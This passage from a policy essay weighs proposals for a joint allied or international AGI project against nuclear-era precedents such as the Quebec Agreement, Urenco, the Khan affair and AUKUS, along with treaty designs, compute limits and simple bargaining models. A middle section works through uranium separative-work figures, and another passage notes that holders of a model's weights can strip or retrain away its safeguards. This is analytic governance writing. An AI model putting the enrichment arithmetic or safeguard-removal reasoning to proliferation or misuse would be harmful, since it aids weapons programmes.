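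Congress then made most sharing illegal. Senator Brien McMahon's bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and legislators renamed its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information". The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act, allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data, even data about civilian uses. A later version of the rule, in the US Code's *Policy of Commission*, forbids exchanges until "effective and enforceable international safeguards" exist, apart from listed exceptions. On those terms, Britain could regain full access only through a settlement that the Soviet Union could block.

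Britain could still bargain with its uranium ore. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, it received half of the available supply, far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. When members of Congress learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947, they disliked both the division of ore and the British veto over American use of the bomb. A new arrangement in January 1948 removed the veto and gave the United States most of the ore. Britain received information in nine agreed areas, though Arneson concedes that the Americans interpreted these more narrowly than Britain wanted.

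Soviet spies had got into the project through the partner countries. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had worked in its Montreal laboratory, and Klaus Fuchs had been at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, also passed secrets to the Soviet Union, so it would have had sources without them. But the British cases did particular damage to the partnership. Brown writes that the exposure of Fuchs in February 1950 ended any small chance of a joint programme.

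The two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958. By then Britain had built atomic and hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Sputnik satellites had made the American military feel vulnerable. Congress changed the law to allow sharing weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress. The United States was willing to share with Britain largely because Britain had shown that it could manage alone. This is discouraging for the allies in Forethought's proposed AGI project, who would stop their own frontier training in return for a share.

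A defender of such a project could fairly argue that a public treaty would be harder to abandon than the wartime promises, which two leaders had made in secret. Truman could hardly have disputed the meaning of a detailed treaty in the same way, and Congress would have known what it was overriding. But Congress could still have overridden the treaty, because in American law a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty.

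### Two attempts at a European share

In the late 1950s European governments began to doubt that the United States would risk its own cities to defend them. France, Italy and West Germany responded with a secret protocol on arms cooperation, including "military applications of atomic energy". *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence* dates the protocol to 25 November 1957, while *A Never-Ending Story* (Moretti, 2017) says the defence ministers signed it on 28 November. In April 1958 the three countries agreed to build an enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in southern France.

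Charles de Gaulle ended the nuclear cooperation after he returned to power in 1958. He wanted a French bomb under French control, and France tested one in February 1960. As the partner closest to building a bomb, France had the least reason to share, like Britain in 1941 and the United States in 1945. Some joint work seems to have continued, because the Italian Ministry of Defense's *Tripartite Military Agreement* (1960) contains progress reports from the agreement's sub-commissions.

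Italy may never have expected to get a bomb this way. Nuti (2011), in *Italy's Nuclear Choices*, thinks the Italian government saw the consortium as another way to press the United States to share its own weapons. Italy did get 30 American Jupiter missiles soon afterwards, but the warheads stayed in American custody. Forethought wants a coalition of allies to use a similar tactic, organising first and then bargaining with Washington.

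The United States offered its allies a larger role through the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of ships that would carry American Polaris missiles and crews from several NATO countries. The main aim was to give West Germany a part in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own. The State Department under George Ball strongly supported the plan, but Pentagon officials were sceptical of a fleet with mixed crews, according to Kustnetsov in *The Multilateral Force debates*.

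Allies would have owned the fleet jointly, but the White House's *Guidelines for Discussions on the Nuclear Defense of the Atlantic Alliance* (1964) required American consent before anyone fired the missiles. President Johnson would reconsider only if the major European nations united under a single political authority that could decide to use nuclear weapons, and every member would also have to approve the change. He also told officials to stop pressing for a binding agreement.

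That left few governments willing to push the plan through. France had opposed it from the beginning, and Britain's new Labour government preferred not to take part and offered an alternative. The US State Department's official history records that NATO approved neither scheme in 1965. Instead, in December 1966 the alliance set up a Nuclear Planning Group where ministers could discuss nuclear policy. In March 1968 Johnson approved arrangements for consulting West Germany about the use of nuclear weapons.

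The Multilateral Force is a close parallel to a US-led AGI project with a permanent American veto. Allies would have paid for an expensive system that they could not use without US consent, and most of them decided that being consulted was enough. An AGI project would offer members more, because they could use its systems every day in their own economies. On military questions, though, they might again prefer consultation to an expensive share with little control.

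### Urenco and the theft of its designs

Urenco is the best evidence that states can share a technology for a long time even when it has direct military use. Its centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium by separating its lighter isotope, uranium-235, from the rest. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, power stations mostly use fuel with 3–5%, and bombs typically need about 90%.

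These percentages make reactor fuel look further from bomb material than it is. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, using this formula:

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are their shares of uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 193 units of separative work. The plant first needs about 27 kilograms of 4% fuel, which take about 143 of those units. Roughly three-quarters of the work is done by the time the uranium is ready for a power station, and the same kind of centrifuge can do the rest.

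Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty at Almelo in March 1970 to develop and exploit gas centrifuges together. Its text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Each country could take an equal share in the joint companies. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government had to agree unanimously before anyone sent the technology abroad. The companies could not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and inspectors would check that they complied.

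The treaty also barred members from using centrifuges to enrich uranium commercially outside the partnership, and a member planning new commercial research had to offer it to the joint company first. No member could leave for ten years. After that, a member could withdraw with a year's notice but would still be bound by its duties on secrecy and peaceful use.

No member has left Urenco. One likely reason is that all three had centrifuge programmes when they began, and none was so far ahead that it would have done much better alone. Leaving also wouldn't have given any of them a decisive advantage over the others, since Britain already had the bomb and the West Germans and the Dutch relied on American protection. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, put Urenco's share of the world enrichment market at nearly 30%.

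The partnership failed badly at secrecy. According to Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had kept an understanding on centrifuge secrecy since 1960. In May 1972 a Dutch subcontractor called FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe. Within a week he was visiting the plant at Almelo with his employers' consent but without official clearance, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005).

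Khan may not have arrived as a spy. He offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister in September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test. Later that year he spent 16 days translating the designs of advanced German centrifuges into Dutch. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British archive file on the affair, reports that he could take documents home to translate and asked colleagues to photograph drawings. The file describes him in one place as cleared only for the lowest grade of secret papers and in another as cleared for much more sensitive ones.

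Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, using a machine adapted from one of the German designs, and had enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, and probably supplied North Korea.

The treaty had rules that should have prevented this. In Hansard (1979), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the energy minister Norman Lamont said that someone from a fourth country could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's agreement. The Dutch never asked for it. The treaty also required them to report a suspected breach without delay, but their partners heard nothing official until long after Khan had left. If Britain had known earlier, it might have acted sooner to restrict exports of inverters, the electrical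 equipment Pakistan was buying to drive its centrifuges. By March 1980 the Dutch government had said that it deeply regretted what had happened, according to Hansard (1980).

Three governments had agreed on one set of rules but left each country to enforce them at home and to prosecute any breach that occurred there. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

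Urenco later restricted access to its centrifuge technology, which now belongs to a separate company that Urenco owns jointly with a French firm. Four governments supervise the technology's security. Hibbs and Rengifo call the enrichment plants "black boxes" because the firms that run them do not have access to the centrifuge technology inside. This is true even of the American plant in New Mexico, although a few regulators and builders have had to see some classified details.

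### What AUKUS shares

AUKUS, a pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, is a more recent arrangement for sharing sensitive technology among very close allies. Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. The United States had previously shared this propulsion technology only with Britain. It plans to sell Australia at least three submarines from the early 2030s, and Britain and Australia will build a later class together.

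Australia will receive the reactors as sealed units that never need refuelling, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It will learn to operate and maintain the reactors but not to make their fuel. The three countries also cooperate on other military technology, including AI. In 2024 the United States lifted many export-licence requirements for its two partners but kept them for a list of especially sensitive items.

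The United States can still back out of selling Australia the submarines. About nine months before transferring one, the president must by law certify that the sale will not weaken the US Navy's undersea forces. American shipyards have been building these submarines more slowly than the navy wants, which could make that certification difficult. Any of the three countries can also leave their 2024 nuclear agreement with a year's notice. Australia has promised $3 billion to expand American shipyards and is relying on a future president to deliver the submarines.

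The United States can share submarine technology with Australia partly because a few Australian submarines would strengthen the American position in the Pacific without threatening the United States. The same would be true of many military uses of AI among allies, but less so of a frontier model that a partner could copy and improve.

### Can AI's military part be split off?

The best public evidence that general-purpose AI already has serious military value comes from hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, for use in securing their software, because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the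 model was at finding them in practice.

A seven-month lead in AI can matter a great deal in a crisis, but it falls some way short of decisive military value, because rivals may soon catch up and defenders can use the same models to repair their software. AI would have decisive value if a lead kept growing, as in the intelligence explosion that Forethought's plan allows for. Without such an explosion, sharing AI would be closer to sharing submarine reactors than to sharing the first atomic bomb.

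The hacking case also shows how a developer can separate military and civilian uses, and the limits of that separation. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This restricted the service customers received, but the dangerous ability was still in the weights. A government with its own copy could run the model without those safeguards or train it to ignore them.

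Customers can learn something from a model without ever seeing its weights. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

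Urenco can sell enriched uranium to power companies without revealing how to build a centrifuge. An AI project that sold access to its model around the world would give away some of its technology with each sale, because other AI companies could study the model's answers to improve their own models.

### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Forethought and others would limit membership to close allies. AUKUS and the revived Anglo-American partnership support this, since in both cases governments shared secrets with partners they had trusted for decades. But limiting membership does not keep out individual spies. Fuchs came from the closest ally, and Khan worked for a subcontractor. An AI project could hire only citizens of member countries, but it would then lose many of the researchers who make an international project attractive. A small membership also would not stop the leading member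 from withdrawing, as the United States did when it ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946.

Tiers of access would let some members use the system without learning how it works. The sealed reactors of AUKUS and Urenco's black boxes are good precedents, and an AI project could let members send requests to a model while a small staff kept the weights and training methods. Distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers, weakens the comparison, though the project could limit the number of requests and watch for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Safety testers would also need to look inside the models, as the American regulators did with the centrifuges. Each such exception needs its own checks, because the mistake over Khan began when someone gave him papers to translate that he should not have seen.

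The Jupiter missiles in Italy are a partial precedent for dividing custody of the model weights. Italian crews operated the missiles and Americans controlled the warheads, so neither could use them in a nuclear attack without the other. But a host government might copy a model's weights while they were decrypted, whereas nobody could copy a warhead by using it. The arrangement also restrained Italy far more than it did the United States, which had many other weapons.

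Forethought wants allies to be able to stop the leading country from using its best AI system. On paper, the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a similar veto over American use of the atomic bomb, but the veto lasted less than five years. Physical keys held by allies would be stronger than a written promise, because the United States would have to break into the system instead of renegotiating. The keys would still fail if the United States had an equally good model elsewhere.

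Monitored use has worked best in civilian nuclear power. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium and measure how much of it is uranium-235, which shows whether the plant is making reactor fuel or something closer to bomb material. An AI project could log every request, but a request to find flaws in a program may look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. The monitors would have to know who sent the request and which computers the sender meant to test.

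Logs of how a member's armed forces used a shared AI model could contain military secrets. A government planning a cyber operation would be very unlikely to let its partners read them, and might insist on a private copy of the model. Urenco could keep its inspections fairly simple because it did not have to supply anything for its members' weapons. An AI project could also exclude military use, but only if its members accepted that their armed forces would go without its best system, or had another system for them to use.

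## Can a joint venture work if outsiders keep building?

A joint venture that lets outsiders build frontier AI has to compete with them, so it can seldom slow down without falling behind. To forbid outside work, its members would need inspectors to find secret projects and penalties to stop them, which are the parts of the Baruch Plan that a joint venture was supposed to avoid.

Some proposals accept that outsiders will keep building. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together, without banning anyone else from building them. It cites June 2026, when European organisations got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and lost it ten days later, because the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. The department lifted the order on 1 July. A partnership would give its members a model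 that no foreign government could take away, and a say in its training and testing. The paper concedes that this would not make the partnership "safety-leaning by default".

### Would rivals slow down without a ban?

Outsiders might restrain themselves if they were frightened enough. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon said they supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

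Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can each race, pause or choose a speed in between. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading AI gets ahead of it, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is intermediate, the companies might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing is no longer stable.

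Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its newest models for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A joint venture could set an example by disclosing its own progress, but it could not make outsiders do the same. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, which have even more reason to hide what they are doing.

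### When would the leading country join?

An example with invented numbers shows when a leading country would gain from a joint project. Suppose it has a 60% chance of reaching AGI first by itself. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, going alone is worth 60 on average. A joint project is worth 130 because partners add money, chips and researchers. The leader owns 52% of it, the American share in Forethought's design. That share is worth 67.6, more than the 60 from going alone, so the leader joins. It would refuse a share below about 46%.

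Now suppose that losing costs 100, because the winner gains a lasting military advantage. Going alone is worth only 20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). The leader could bring its main rival into the project, but the rival might run a secret programme and win with that. If *d* is the chance of this happening, joining is worth:

67.6(1 − d) − 100d

This is more than 20 only if *d* is below about 0.28.

Because the leader has so much to lose, verification matters more than how shares and votes are divided. If *d* is 20%, joining is worth about 34 to the leader. Raising its share from 52% to 60% would add about 8, while inspections that halved *d* would add about 17. Even if the leader owned the whole project, it would refuse to join if *d* were above 48%.

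The same limit applies if the rival stays outside and keeps building. In that case *d* is the chance that the rival wins openly. That chance is 40% if the leader goes alone, and an allied project would have to bring it below 28% to be worth joining.

The result also depends on how confident the leader is:

| Leader's chance of winning alone | Value of going alone | Highest chance of cheating it would accept |
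|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 28% |
| 70% | 40 | 16% |
| 80% | 60 | 5% |
| 90% | 80 | None, since joining is worth at most 67.6 |

A country that is nearly sure of winning has little reason to share with a rival, however good the inspectors are. The United States was in a similar position in 1946.

So far the example assumes that winning is safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is extremely dangerous for everyone, so each state would prefer to cooperate if it trusted the other to do so. Verification could then be good enough even if it were far from perfect. Suppose a race brings a 20% chance of a disaster worth -100 to every country, and a joint project avoids it. For a leader with an 80% chance of winning, going alone is now worth 28 instead of 60, and it would accept a 24% chance of cheating instead of 5%. Whether governments would join depends heavily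 on how dangerous they think the race is.

### How long would a lead last?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country would probably take a couple of years. Even a joint venture between the two superpowers would therefore eventually need some way to restrain everyone else.

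*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a longer catch-up time. The follower in its model also starts six months behind, but 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. The follower loses that source when the leader stops, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

The leader can use this time to respond if it catches the other side cheating. But both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so the time a secret programme would need to catch up keeps shrinking, to only 5.74 months after two years. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile in month 19, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. By then, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than one of the countries gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to nearly 32 months, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start.

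The inputs are assumptions, so month 19 is too uncertain to plan around. The more useful result is that an agreement can become unsafe even if everyone keeps to it. A limit on new chips would delay this, but it would also need inspectors.

Inspectors cannot stop a member from breaking an agreement openly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification would still make an agreement more stable, because a country that broke it would find it harder to build a large lead.

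### Giving the project a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would ban anyone in the world outside the consortium's laboratory from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger jobs, and would check one another's enforcement. They would also stop exports of advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

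The laboratory's researchers would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. Every member would share in the benefits, starting with scientific and medical discoveries, but only a vetted group would work on the most advanced research. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

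This would be a very strict limit today. EFAI, the modest European laboratory launched in December 2026, expects enough chip time for about 140 times as many operations in a year. The limit would also have to keep falling because, according to Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After five years, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 4 × 10²¹ to block the same models, and consumer computers might eventually be powerful enough to train them. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal report would have reserved research on atomic explosives for the Authority.

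Inspectors would also have to deal with distributed training, in which data centres in different places work on the same model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey welcome it as a way for European countries to pool their chips. Developers have not yet shown that the newer techniques work for the largest models, but if the techniques do, a country evading a ban could spread a training run across many smaller sites.

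The MAGIC paper leaves political feasibility aside. It suggests that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and turn them into a treaty. But governments would then have to agree on the ban before there was a laboratory to reward them for it.

### Controlling chips instead of banning projects

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tries to centralise frontier AI without banning private projects. National regulation would come first, and three international institutions would build on it:

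- An International AI Agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set safety standards, monitor whether countries followed them and eventually inspect the largest data centres.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only countries that met those standards import the most advanced chips.
- A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would do the largest training runs.

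Chipmakers would offer their newest chips to the partnership first, and might eventually sell them only to the partnership. Once it had moved on to the next generation, other developers could buy the older chips and still legally train models on them.

For a company that could not buy the chips, this would feel much like a ban. But it should be easier to enforce, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each controlled type of nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

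Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who would probably have no formal votes. He would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, but reassure it by sharing edited risk assessments and perhaps allowing inspections. He also thinks a training run would be harder to hide in a project with many governments than in a national one.

The Future of Life Institute gave a $15,000 grant to support an earlier version of Belfield's idea, which proposed one central facility and a separate inspection agency that would supervise the release of the facility's models. That version was an international scientific project, whereas the later paper calls a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

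Leaving China out makes the partnership easier to create but weakens its claim to control frontier AI. It would work only as long as China could not make or smuggle enough advanced chips. Belfield thought in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency in chips was years or even decades away, but he accepted that export controls encourage countries to seek it. China might also organise a rival project with other excluded countries.

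### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

Some critics think that governments should drop the idea of a shared laboratory and go straight to regulation. They argue that governments are likely to fund a public laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. They think a pause combined with a merger of those companies would help much more, but they do not expect the companies' leaders to agree to it. In their view, enforcement and political will are scarcer than research. They want an international treaty that sets red lines, meaning dangers that no developer may create, and then an inspection agency like the IAEA.

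Starting with limited rules has worked in other fields. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* observes that cooperation on civil aviation and nuclear safety began with narrow, practical measures. It suggests that countries should agree on what counts as a critical AI incident and report each one within about 72 hours. That would be much easier than founding a laboratory, but it would not stop anyone from building frontier AI.

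The criticism is fair for most of the laboratories that governments have considered. EFAI, for instance, will have no power over any other developer. But inspection has problems too, and Lawfare points to the difficulties that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have had in Iran, Syria and Russia.

The nuclear precedent also fits poorly with the order the critics prefer. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, about a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's model agreement for thorough inspections came only in the early 1970s. From the start, the agency's job was to spread the benefits of nuclear energy as well as to check that nobody used its help to make weapons. Countries therefore had something to gain from joining an organisation that would later inspect them more closely.

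A shared AI project could offer a similar reward. In the example, a perfectly enforced halt is worth 0 to both countries because neither wins nor loses. Racing is worth 20 to the leader, so it would refuse a halt but accept a joint project worth 67.6. The rival has only a 40% chance of winning, so racing is worth −20 to it. It would accept a halt if its losses of secrets and independence from inspections came to less than 20. If it also received 23% of the joint project, the share that Forethought would leave for later buyers, it would accept losses of almost 50.

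*Who's Driving?* (2025) also argues that working together on AGI could produce gains as well as limit harm, whereas nuclear cooperation only limits harm. Participants would then gain more by cooperating than by cheating, provided that there was credible verification, penalties that rose with the severity of the offence, and control over who could join.

The reward matters less if governments think disaster is likely. In the example, the leader would accept a simple halt once the chance of a race ending in disaster exceeded about one in six. This explains much of the disagreement. People who think the danger is very high see little need for a shared laboratory, while a government that thinks it is lower might accept inspections only in return for a share of the technology. The reward would fail if China regarded a project with an American majority as a defeat, because China would then place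 very little value on its 23%.

### Alternatives or stages?

A partnership like the one Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want is an alternative to inspection. It needs no power over outsiders, and it gives its members access to AI while the race continues. But a project meant to be the only one building frontier AI also needs inspection. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves say an auditing body could complement MAGIC. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would include both a monitoring agency and a joint laboratory. It would begin with a core group of countries and eventually apply to all.

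The plans differ mainly in their order. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from ControlAI, starts with measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

| Plan | First step | When joint or controlled development begins | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | National bans in the United States and a few other countries | With the treaty that makes the bans international | A possible sponsor |
| Belfield | National rules and shared testing | After a pilot project among allies | Outside, with agreements at the end |
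| Scher and colleagues | A halt, with inspection and penalties | Only after major progress on safety | A leader of the agreement from the start |
| *A Narrow Path* | A ban on developing superintelligence | After stable international institutions exist | Essential, according to a critic of the plan |

Belfield's order has a serious weakness. If the allied project succeeds, the United States becomes more confident of winning, and the example suggests it would then accept much less risk of Chinese cheating. China would also have more reason to fear the project. An agreement with China would probably be easier to reach before the allies build a large lead.

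Scher and colleagues have the more logical order, but their plan imposes heavy restrictions before anyone benefits. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and ban keeping more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored site. They admit that the political will for this does not exist. They expect the halt to last years, possibly decades, which would be difficult to sustain if monitoring became harder as quickly as it does in Gan's model.

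Joint work on safety and verification could fill the gap without requiring members to share their strongest models, and it would give them some benefit while the main restrictions were in force. In Gan's example, verified safety research on both sides extends cooperation from about 19 to 25.5 months. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that an AGI project develop the technology for checking international agreements. A Cold War precedent is the 1988 joint experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

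The most sensible order is therefore to track chips and report incidents first, then work together on inspection methods and safety research, and build a shared frontier system only if inspectors can reliably find secret programmes. This resembles Brundage's plan, except that the main rival would have to take part from the start.

Thorough inspections can also show a rival where to strike, which was already a problem in 1946. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that limited forms of verification, agreed in advance, are unlikely to raise the risk of military escalation. However, limited inspections might not find enough. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path* argues that ControlAI's treaty would probably struggle in China because it makes unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. An offer to share the project could make China more willing to accept inspectors, but it would still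 have to let them into its data centres before the United States could safely share anything of military value.
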